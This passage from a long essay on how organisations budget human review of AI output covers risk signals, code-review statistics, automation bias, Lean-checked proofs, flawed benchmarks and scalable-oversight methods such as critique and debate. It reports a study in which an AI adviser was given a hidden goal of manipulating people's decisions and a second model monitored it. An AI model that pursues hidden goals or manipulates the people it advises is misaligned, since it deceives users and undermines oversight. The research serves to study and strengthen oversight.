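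Working alone, two of the systems were almost equally accurate, with GPT-5.4 right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% for Sonnet 5. At 300 cases a day, GPT-5.4 would therefore need about 29 more reviews each day. An organisation that chose between them by accuracy alone would miss this difference in reviewers' workload.

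The target is low, since nearly a quarter of the verdicts would still be wrong. Chatrath and colleagues also had to assume how often human reviewers succeed, and they suggest reporting the weakest reviewer performance at which a policy would still meet its target. The hospital can do a similar calculation. If the 25 riskiest drafts contain six errors, checking them beats skimming only if the doctor catches more than 40% of those six. Chatrath and colleagues fix the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, which guards against choosing a threshold that did well only by luck.

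### When the model is confidently wrong

A model's confidence is a convenient risk signal, but it does not flag errors the model makes with high confidence. Suppose a patient's record contains an out-of-date drug list and the hospital's model copies it into a draft. The model might assign a high probability to every word, and a ranking by confidence would then place the draft among the safest of the day.

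*Beyond accuracy* shows how much a confidence rule can depend on technical details. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics. It compared eight ways of setting up the model, such as giving it examples or asking it to reason first. All eight matched human coders' labels at similar rates, from 68.2% to 70.3%. A hypothetical rule sent a label to human review whenever the model's probability score fell below 0.99.

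With the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of labels. The unflagged labels matched the human coders 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all labels. Nearly two-thirds of the mismatches were therefore among the flagged labels, so the signal was useful, but about one in six unflagged labels was still a mismatch. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, almost every score was close to one, and the rule flagged only 0.9% of labels. The rest matched the human coders 68.7% of the time, almost the same as 68.5% for all labels.

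The experiment does not prove that reasoning makes models overconfident, because when the model reasoned first, the software may have read the score from a point before the final answer. The score may therefore not have measured confidence in that answer. But an organisation could easily make the same mistake in its own software, and its review rule would then select almost nothing.

Across the eight set-ups, the same threshold flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of labels. At those rates, the hospital's doctor would have between three and 123 drafts to check each day, and checking 123 carefully would take nearly 25 hours. It is safer to rank the drafts and check as many as time allows, because then a model update can't change the workload without warning.

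Disagreement between several runs of a model is another possible signal, and it has the same weakness. In the *Beyond accuracy* experiment, the eight set-ups disagreed on 24.3% of questions. Reviewing only those would have missed 191 questions that all eight labelled the same way but the human coders labelled differently. These were just over half of the standard set-up's mismatches. Some of the model's labels for the 191 may be defensible. A question about a women's refuge, for example, can reasonably count as crime or as social welfare.

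The hospital could instead use signals that do not come from the model, such as the number of drugs a patient takes, poor kidney function or a transfer between wards. It should test any signal on drafts that clinicians have already marked and count how many of the errors fall among the 25 drafts ranked riskiest. It could also reserve five of the doctor's 25 daily places for drafts picked at random from the rest. After 100 days, those 500 drafts would contain about a dozen errors if the signal worked as assumed, and about 20 if it did no better than chance.

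### What happened to review when programmers wrote more code

Software development provides detailed evidence of what people do when there is more output than they can review, because programmers' tools record each comment and approval. When a developer submits a change, a colleague normally examines it before anyone merges it into the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double their output with AI. By April 2026, each developer was submitting about 1.8 times as many changes. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review.

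If the 1.8-fold rise applies to the same period, people reviewed nearly 40% more changes per developer than before, even though they reviewed a smaller percentage of all changes. On that assumption, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about fivefold.

It is hard to tell whether quality suffered. Developers merged about the same share of changes as before, but this is weak evidence because the company had changed how it decides what to merge. The number of times developers undid an earlier change rose 1.4 times, more slowly than the number of changes. That is mildly reassuring, but developers undo only errors that somebody notices. The figures also come from a single company, and records of human reviews do not show how closely the reviewer read.

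Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of attention in reviewers' comments. They analysed 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, and compared early 2024, before the coding agents they track were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. The table leaves out accounts that merged 300 or more changes in any quarter. The last two rows are calculated from their published monthly totals.

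| | Early 2024 | June 2026, AI-assisted changes | June 2026, other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 71% | 79% |
| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Relative to early 2024 | 100% | 36% | 46% |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 772 | 603 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter, so most of the per-line decline comes from changes growing longer. If the extra lines needed as much scrutiny as the old ones, reviewers were spreading their attention more thinly. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which people may not need to read line by line.

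Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, or leave three remarks about spelling and miss a serious fault. Bodkin and colleagues counted only comments attached to particular lines and left out reviewers' summaries. They could detect AI use only where a tool had left a trace, so the "other" column also contains AI-written code, which makes the difference between the last two columns hard to interpret. They say the decline suggests reduced attention, which seems right. They also cite earlier research in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release, so the measure has some value.

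The clearest drop is among the accounts the table leaves out, which often use automation tools to submit many changes. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Among code collections that were active throughout the study, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so part of the drop comes from a change in the mix of projects. Bodkin and colleagues defined this group of accounts by volume and did not establish how much of its code came from AI.

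Other studies of code review report mixed results. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source changes that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five AI agents attracted more comments on average than changes from people. Changes from all five still merged faster, possibly because they were narrower in scope.

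### Automation bias and falling vigilance

Reviewers who have enough time may still check too little. One reason is automation bias: the machine's suggestion is already on the page and is usually right, so accepting it takes no effort and seldom causes a visible problem. Another is that people become less vigilant when they watch for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge's work on industrial automation drew on laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The hospital's doctor would have to check drafts for five hours, and most of them would be sound.

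A better model makes this harder. Naito cites research showing that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain. Suppose an update cuts the hospital's error rate from 4% to 0.4%, and the catch rate of a careful check drops from 80% to 50% because the doctors now almost never find errors. If they check every draft, the residual error rate falls from 0.8% to 0.2%, so patients are safer. But if the hospital reused the old catch rate in its assurance case, it would calculate a residual error rate of 0.08% (0.4% × 0.2) and wrongly conclude that it had met its target of one in a thousand.

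Time pressure has a similar effect even without AI. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. The study is more persuasive than a laboratory task because it examines real work, but it does not test automation bias.

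People do not always defer to machines. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the AI-written changes that developers reviewed received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. This suggests that the main loss at that company was in the changes that no person looked at.

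Reviewers can also be too suspicious. Naito cites experiments in which labelling a text as AI-generated made readers rate it less accurate, whether or not it was true. A reviewer who distrusts sound and faulty drafts equally will raise more false alarms without getting better at telling the two apart.

This gives the hospital another reason to use a good risk signal. If the 25 riskiest drafts contain six errors, the doctor will find an error in about every fifth draft and has a reason to keep looking. The hospital could also split the five hours into shorter sessions and make a named doctor answerable for each summary, though this is fair only if that doctor has the 12 minutes to review it.

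### Placing human decisions at a few points

An organisation can also save reviewers' time by asking for their judgement only where it matters most. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* on social science research that AI carried out from the initial question to a draft paper. They ran the process 280 times, always with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

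The main experiment compared two versions of the process on four datasets, with 25 runs of each version on each dataset. In the unconstrained version, the model did everything, including writing the code that prepared the data and calculated the results. In the constrained version, the model only reasoned and wrote, while fixed, repeatable code handled the data and the statistics. A person also had to approve the work at three gates: the choice of research question, the strategy for separating cause from coincidence, and the decision to publish. The person approved the question and the strategy before seeing the results, so the results could not influence either choice.

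Three experts then judged every run without being told which version had produced it. They asked whether the available data could answer the question, whether the causal reasoning was credible, and whether the text matched the results.

| Share of runs | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 37% | 83% |
| Credible causal reasoning | 31% | 65% |
| Text consistent with the results | 29% | 78% |
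| Critical failure | 72% | 16% |

The gap was widest on the least familiar dataset, a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where critical failures fell from 88% to 16%. Fabrications, such as invented references, were the main fault in 21 unconstrained runs and three constrained ones.

The 16% failure rate makes the constrained process look better than it was. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success when the person at a gate refused to approve a study because of a flaw, since no unreliable claim went out. That is why 35% of constrained runs could lack credible causal reasoning while only 16% counted as failures. This rule makes sense for judging safety, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how much usable research the process delivers. Only the constrained version could produce a record that ended in a refusal, so the experts could also have guessed the source of those records.

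In one study, the model proposed to estimate how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural residents with urban ones. This comparison is valid only if the two groups had similar trends before the scheme began, and the fixed code showed that they did not. The AI reviewers at first understated the problem and treated narrower samples as a possible solution. After several rounds of review, the flaw was explicit, and the person at the final gate refused to publish the study.

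The constrained version differed in both its gates and its fixed code, so Zhu and colleagues did 80 more runs on two of the datasets to separate their effects. Each cell shows the number of failures in 20 runs.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) |
| Model-written code | 9 (45%) | 14 (70%) |

With fixed code, there were three fewer failures in 20 runs with the gates than in 20 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Combining the runs with and without fixed code gives 13 failures in 40 runs with gates and 21 in 40 without, which is still not statistically significant by the usual standard. The evidence for fixed code is stronger, with 11 failures in 40 runs that used it and 23 in 40 that did not. The experiment therefore supports using the two together, but it does not establish how much the human decisions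 contributed on their own.

It also leaves the budgeting question open, because Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the person spent at each gate or whether another person would have decided differently. They offer a mathematical model instead. For each block of work, it gives the best share of a researcher's oversight effort to spend at a gate as

*λ* = ln(*χnA* / *Z*) / *A*

where *n* is the number of candidate outputs the AI generates, *χ* describes how tightly their quality clusters, and *A* and *Z* are the productivity of effort at the gate and of general oversight. With *χ* = 2 and *A* = *Z* = 4, for example, the share is 58% for five candidates and 75% for ten. If *χnA* is no larger than *Z*, the best share is zero and the block needs no gate of its own. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real review, so the formula cannot yet set a timetable. Zhu and Wang had also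 built the system under test, and they and Zhang tried it with only one model.

The hospital could still copy the division of labour. Suppose half of its 12 daily errors concern doses, and ordinary software that compares each dose with the prescription chart catches 90% of those, or 5.4. The doctor can then spend the 300 minutes on the 25 drafts most likely to contain other kinds of error. If those drafts contain three of the remaining six errors and the doctor catches 80% of those errors, or 2.4, the doctor and software together catch 7.8 errors a day, compared with 4.8 for the doctor alone and 9.6 for twelve doctors. The software could not detect a dose that was already wrong on the chart, and someone would have to deal with its false alarms.

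## Deciding whether a person can check the output at all

Software can take over the dose check because it only has to compare a number with the correct one on the prescription chart, but no chart records which events in a patient's stay mattered most. Before an organisation hires reviewers or divides up their hours, it needs to know whether anyone could find an error in the output, and how much effort that would take.

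### Sorting outputs by the cost of a check

| What a check costs | General example | At the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can do it | A formal proof, or code with a test suite | Whether each dose matches the prescription chart |
| Little, once someone has found the answer | 8,051 = 83 × 97 | Whether the record supports a stated allergy |
| About as much as producing the output | Whether a summary of 200 pages omits anything important | The same question, for a patient with a long stay |
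| Nobody can do it now | Whether one forecast gave the right probability | Whether a patient's chance of returning within a month is 17% |

It takes 23 attempts to find the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn, but only one multiplication to confirm that they are 83 and 97. If a model claimed that 8,053 is prime, which is true, the obvious way to confirm it by hand would be to try all 24 primes up to 89, because the claim rules out every possible factor. Checking for omissions is similar. A doctor can confirm a stated allergy from one page of the record, but has to read the whole record to confirm that it mentions no others.

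A single sentence can contain both kinds of claim. If a summary states that a patient takes warfarin and no other blood thinner, it is easy to check that the patient takes warfarin but harder to check that they take no other blood thinner. It is therefore better to sort individual claims than whole documents.

A person cannot check the forecast in the bottom row on its own, but the hospital can check many such forecasts together in system review. If the model gives 1,000 patients a 17% chance of returning within the month, about 170 of them should return, and 250 returns would show that the forecasts were too low.

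The effort a check takes can also change. If a model gives a page number for each fact, those facts are easier to confirm, but the page numbers don't help a reviewer find omissions. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. Researchers in this field try to reduce the effort further by using machine-written critiques, debates between models, or tasks split into smaller parts.

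### The verification dilemma

Relins and Birks, whose doubts about expert evaluation came up earlier, have a separate argument against human-in-the-loop review. They accept that it works for narrow AI such as face matching, where an officer decides whether the match makes sense given everything else about the case. Nobody asks the officer to check the system's workings. When a language model writes a summary or an assessment, it does the officer's own analytical work, and the argument then runs as follows:

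1. To find an error in the analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently.
2. If the reviewer can do that, the model's contribution was redundant.
3. If the reviewer cannot, proper verification means "replicating the very work the system was introduced to perform".

Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation can have the full time saving or meaningful oversight, but not both. The third step of their argument is about the time that verification takes, and they do not claim that verification is impossible. A reviewer who lacks the expertise to do the work is worse off, because they cannot even check the output by repeating the work.

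The argument is easier to test as a comparison of times. An AI system saves time only if

time to check + time to correct < time to do the work unaided.

Suppose a doctor at the invented hospital needs 20 minutes to produce an ordinary discharge summary from scratch, 12 to read the record and 8 to write. Checking the model's draft still takes the 12 minutes of reading. If the doctor rejects 8% of drafts and each correction takes 10 minutes, corrections add an average of 0.8 minutes per summary. The hospital therefore saves 7.2 minutes per summary. It would save 20 if nobody checked the drafts, so review removes almost two-thirds of the possible saving.

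Reading a patient's 200-page record at a minute a page takes 200 minutes, and writing takes perhaps another 10. A doctor who checks the tool's draft properly still has to read the record, so the tool saves at most 10 minutes out of 210, or less than 5%. Relins and Birks are nearly right about this patient. For the ordinary patient, the drawback they identify is real, but the tool is still worth having.

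Their second step is also hasty. A ward doctor who has treated a patient all week may already know the correct account and not need the model's analysis, but still be glad not to have to type it. This depends on who reviews the draft, however. A doctor who has never met the patient must read the record, and even the ward doctor may not know what happened on the night shift.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

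Relins and Birks apply the dilemma to tasks such as synthesis, summarising and narrative assessment. For other tasks, checking an output can take far less effort than producing it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, relies on this difference. Reviewers do not have to be better than the AI at producing an output, as long as they can verify it. For example, a developer who could not write an optimal sorting program can verify that one works.

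That example is only partly convincing. To confirm that a program has put 1,000 names in alphabetical order, the developer has to compare each name with the next, which takes 999 comparisons. The developer must also check the original list to confirm that no name is missing. Even after checking a hundred sorted lists, the developer would still need a proof to show that the program will sort every list correctly.

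*HAIF* acknowledges that no available person will be able to verify some AI output. For such cases it recommends automated testing and formal verification, "not performative human review", and it advises against delegating a task at a level where nobody can verify the result. Relins and Birks would add that an organisation should prefer a narrow tool wherever it can build one. The hospital could follow this advice by forecasting readmissions with a purpose-built statistical model, which it can test on past patients, and using the language model only to write the summary.

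### What a partial check supports

Reviewers often check part of an output because a full check would cost too much. This is reasonable if the organisation claims to have checked only that part. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes the problem in spatial biology, which studies where cells and molecules lie within a tissue. Running an AI-written analysis shows that the code executes, but to judge whether the analysis is scientifically suitable, a biologist may have to compare it with the tissue images and know the specimen.

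Software tests have the same limitation. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, who tested general-purpose models on programming tasks chosen because a machine could check success. Code that passed the tests was often still unfit for use. A test suite checks the behaviour its writers thought of, and may not check whether anyone else can maintain the code.

Reading a sample of pages is an unreliable way to find omissions. A doctor who reads ten random pages of a 200-page record has a 5% chance of seeing a fact that appears on only one page, and about a 23% chance if it appears on five. Reading the allergy sheet and the latest prescription chart would be more useful than reading random pages. The hospital could then make a claim about the allergies on that sheet, but not about the pages nobody read.

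Another way to reduce the work is to repeat the whole job for a small random sample of summaries. Relins and Birks's dilemma is much less of a problem here, because replicating 100 summaries takes the same amount of work whether the hospital produces 300 a day or 3,000. The sample shows how often the model leaves something out, but it does not protect patients whose summaries were not sampled.

### What a Lean proof certifies

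Mathematics offers the best chance of replacing human checking altogether. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that an average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Expert referees could not keep up with that pace. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the release included a proof in Lean, which software can check, for about 42% of the main results.

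Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks mathematical arguments by machine. A person or a model writes the theorem as a precise formal statement, then writes a proof in the same language. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems under fixed rules of logic. Anyone with a computer can repeat the check. They should also make sure that the author has added no extra axioms and has not used the keyword "sorry", which lets a user leave a gap in a proof.

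A successful check shows that the formal statement is true, given the axioms, but not that it means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalises a theorem about fluids and mistakenly includes two conditions that no fluid can meet at once. The theorem is then true only because it applies to no fluid, just as "every even prime above two is a perfect square" is true because no such prime exists. Lean would still accept a proof of it. A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, though this is usually far less work than reading a long proof.

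*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a proposal for checking AI-produced research, gives this job to the person responsible for the claim. That person states the claims and the conditions for accepting them before any tools run. Afterwards, the records direct attention to claims on which the tools disagree or reach no conclusion. The proposal acknowledges that if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the claim will appear to have no problems, and only someone who knows the intended meaning will notice the error.

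Formal proof can also be useful outside research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) suggests using it to verify that security policies are consistent, that a smart contract (an agreement that software carries out) limits liability to a set amount, or that a critical algorithm is correct. It describes these problems as easier than formalising research mathematics. The invented hospital might prove that its software blocks every summary listing a drug named among the patient's allergies. Even with a valid proof, a patient whose record names penicillin could still go home with amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, because the engineers had proved the wrong requirement.

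### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Readers may also assume that a Lean proof confirms the written proof published beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it may not. In one of their examples, a user gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a faulty argument that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The wrong version gives −1 at *x* = 0, where *p*(*x*) is really 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was correct, but the user's own argument was still wrong.

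They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 the company announced a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model spent about 88 hours developing the solution and another 17 on formalisation and verification. One estimate in the written paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order *m* using derivatives of the input up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker result and cannot confirm the paper's estimate. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a substantially different argument.

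Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem would be secure, but the paper would still need ordinary refereeing. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the paper's intermediate results, because the Lean check may not cover them as the paper states them.

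Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will ever stop. The result concerns all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare one paper with its Lean code line by line, but nobody should expect software to make that comparison reliably in every case.

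### The results without a formal proof

If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results came without a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and admits that some unformalised results may contain faults. The company had been more cautious with ten results it published on 1 August, supplying a formal proof for each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

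The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised another 14, which Mint says had problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations.

Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but this is not an error rate. Like the errors in the hospital's log, they are only the ones somebody noticed, and experts had probably not yet read most of the others closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the results nobody has formalised.

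Checking those results requires specialists, and unclear writing can make their work harder. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of its author tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. The author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and the model called at least one prominent result a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the result, because the model can also be wrong. For now, a proof that specialists cannot follow counts as an output that nobody can check, even though a clearer version might be easy to verify.

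Secrecy can also prevent people from checking an output. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics, rests on firm foundations. According to Hindustan Times, the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. At ten minutes a page, one reading would take 191 hours. Mathematicians outside the committee cannot read the proof yet, so they have no evidence of their own that it is correct.

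A formal proof also does not show whether a result is new or whether it matters. Techno-Science points out that a proof may establish something already known. Mathematicians can check for this by searching the literature, but the value of a new result is a matter of judgement, and the conference committees described earlier often disagreed on such judgements.

### Asking authors to grade their own research question

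Most research does not end in a theorem that Lean could check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues looked for another way to judge it. They gave AI agents the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, and the papers' authors graded the results. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

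The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help but did not make substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. If the organisers had checked only whether the experiments ran, they would have recorded two successes.

These authors were unusually well placed to judge because they had already done the research themselves. In Relins and Birks's terms, the AI's work was redundant for them. The method therefore suits testing what agents can do, but an organisation could not use it for every study it wants agents to carry out, because somebody would first have to do each study by hand.

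Kirgis and colleagues describe their evidence as early, and two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. Authors may also undervalue approaches that differ from their own. Still, a reviewer who knew less about the question would have been more likely to mistake good engineering for good research.

### When the reference answers are wrong

Organisations that cannot afford such experts for every output often ask them to write answers or tests in advance. A machine can then score any number of outputs against these, treating them as correct. But the experts can make mistakes, and the machine will repeat each mistake whenever it uses the answer or test that contains it.

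FrontierMath is a set of expert-level mathematics problems designed, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, to test the limits of the best AI systems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected edition in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the hardest tier, which launched with 50 problems, now had 43. Specialists wrote these problems, so expertise alone did not prevent the errors.

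Software benchmarks have had similar trouble. Software developers screened the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release. A model solves a problem if its code passes the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

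That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84%, or lower if the other 362 problems also have faulty tests. The 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the full benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that models kept failing. This was sensible, since a capable model that repeatedly fails a problem may have written correct code that a faulty test rejects. But examining failures would not reveal tests that are too lenient, like those in Rein's study, which someone can find only by examining code that passed.

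OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A high score could therefore partly reflect memorization, and a model that had memorized the expected solution might pass a test that rejected other correct code.

The invented hospital would face the same difficulty when clinicians mark summaries to estimate the model's error rate. Suppose they correctly mark 90% of the faulty summaries as wrong, and also mark 2% of the sound ones as wrong. The measured error rate is

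(true error rate × 0.90) + (1 − true error rate) × 0.02.

| True error rate | Faulty and marked wrong | Sound but marked wrong | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 0.4% | 0.36% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

At the model's present error rate, about a third of the recorded errors are mistakes by the clinicians who wrote the answers, and that share grows as the model improves. If an updated model made a tenth as many errors, the measured rate would fall by only a little more than half, and about 85% of the recorded errors would be the clinicians' mistakes.

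A second clinician could re-examine every summary that the first one marked as wrong. In a sample of 1,000, this would be about 55 summaries at the present error rate, or 11 hours' work, and it would remove many of the false errors. To look for the four faulty summaries that the first clinician marked as sound, the second would also have to check some of the other 945.

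## Using AI assistance to check difficult outputs

Clinicians' time is expensive, so the hospital might ask a model to do part of the checking. Researchers in scalable oversight have tried several ways of doing this. The goal is complementarity, in which people and AI together judge more accurately than either does alone. A reviewer who becomes more accurate with a model's help hasn't met this standard if the model would have been even more accurate alone.

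### What each form of help leaves to the person

| Form of help | What the model does | What the person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written critique | Lists possible errors in an output | Whether each criticism is right, and what the critique missed |
| Debate | Two copies argue for opposing answers | Which side is right, when both may be persuasive |
| Splitting the task | Breaks a question into smaller ones and answers some of them | The open questions, the model's answers, and whether the parts add up to the original question |
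| Alternative answers | Offers its two or three likeliest answers with reasons | Which one is right, or whether all are wrong |
| Routing | Answers the items on which it is confident and passes on the rest | The items passed on, and how far to trust the model's confidence |

A critique helps most with errors that are hard to find but easy to confirm. Searching a 200-page record for omissions takes over three hours, but if a critique points to a penicillin allergy on page 143 that the summary leaves out, a doctor can confirm it in a minute. Suppose a model raises 30 objections a day to the invented hospital's 300 drafts, six of them are correct, and the doctor spends two minutes checking each objection. The doctor then catches six errors in an hour, compared with 4.8 in five hours reviewing the 25 riskiest drafts. The other six errors remain, and finding them takes as long as before.

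### Early experiments

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues studied self-critique, in which a model criticises its own output. That year Bowman and colleagues worked on measuring progress in scalable oversight using sandwiching, an approach Cotra had proposed. Researchers pick a task on which the model does better than its supervisors but worse than specialists. The supervisors try to reach the right answer with the model's help, and the researchers check their answers against the specialists'.

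Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. It did better than individual people, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results for debate too. Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. In that set-up, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped the judges more. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without a hidden text, judges who used debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question directly. A doctor who can open the patient's record is in a position that resembles Kenton's set-up,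 but a doctor with no time to read 200 pages is closer to Khan's judges.

### Warnings from a second model

Some critiques concern the adviser's conduct instead of its answer. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, while talking to an AI adviser. In half the conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Some participants also received private warnings from a second, less capable model that watched for manipulation.

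Advisers with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time without warnings and 30.4% with them. But the warnings also led people talking to an honest adviser to make the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often.

Whether such warnings are worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If a share *p* of conversations is manipulative, and both kinds of wrong decision do equal harm, the warnings help on balance when

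35.0 × *p* > 8.6 × (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 20%. If only 4% of conversations were manipulative, the warnings would prevent 1.4 bad decisions per hundred conversations and cause about eight. The real balance may be better, since being manipulated could do more harm than being too cautious. People who hesitated to give an honest coding assistant access to a folder, for example, usually offered it the specific files instead. But a model that criticises the hospital's drafts would have a similar problem, because 96% of them are sound.

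### Debate with human judges

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

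| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge questions a single model that defends one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group votes after reading a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A group votes, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved judgement but a single advocate did not, so asking the model to defend a draft may not help a reviewer check it. The effect of debate was modest, though. Guessing would be right half the time, and the judges who read debates started ten points behind those who questioned a single advocate, so they had more mistakes to correct. The voting figures come from regrouping existing participants' answers, so they do not separately confirm the result. Discussion among the judges after a debate did not improve their accuracy.

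Debate also seems to help more in some settings than in others. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helped people assess claims about COVID-19 more than a single advocate did, with the largest benefit (15.2%) for people who held mainstream beliefs. But when Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers two opposing write-ups, the fact-checkers' accuracy hardly changed. Debate may be better at weakening a mistaken belief than at settling a fact that someone could look up.

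A human may not be the most accurate judge of a debate. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance, but it was still much more accurate than the human judges. The comparison is imperfect because the models, unlike the human judges, had not been selected for false beliefs. Still, an organisation that uses a human judge needs to know whether that person corrects errors the model would otherwise make.

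### Opportunity and risk

Shi, Christ and colleagues measured this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), using 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deceptive messages, checking facts and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The 416 participants gave 35,613 judgements. For each item, three people answered without help, three saw alternative answers from a model, and three worked through the task in smaller parts. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

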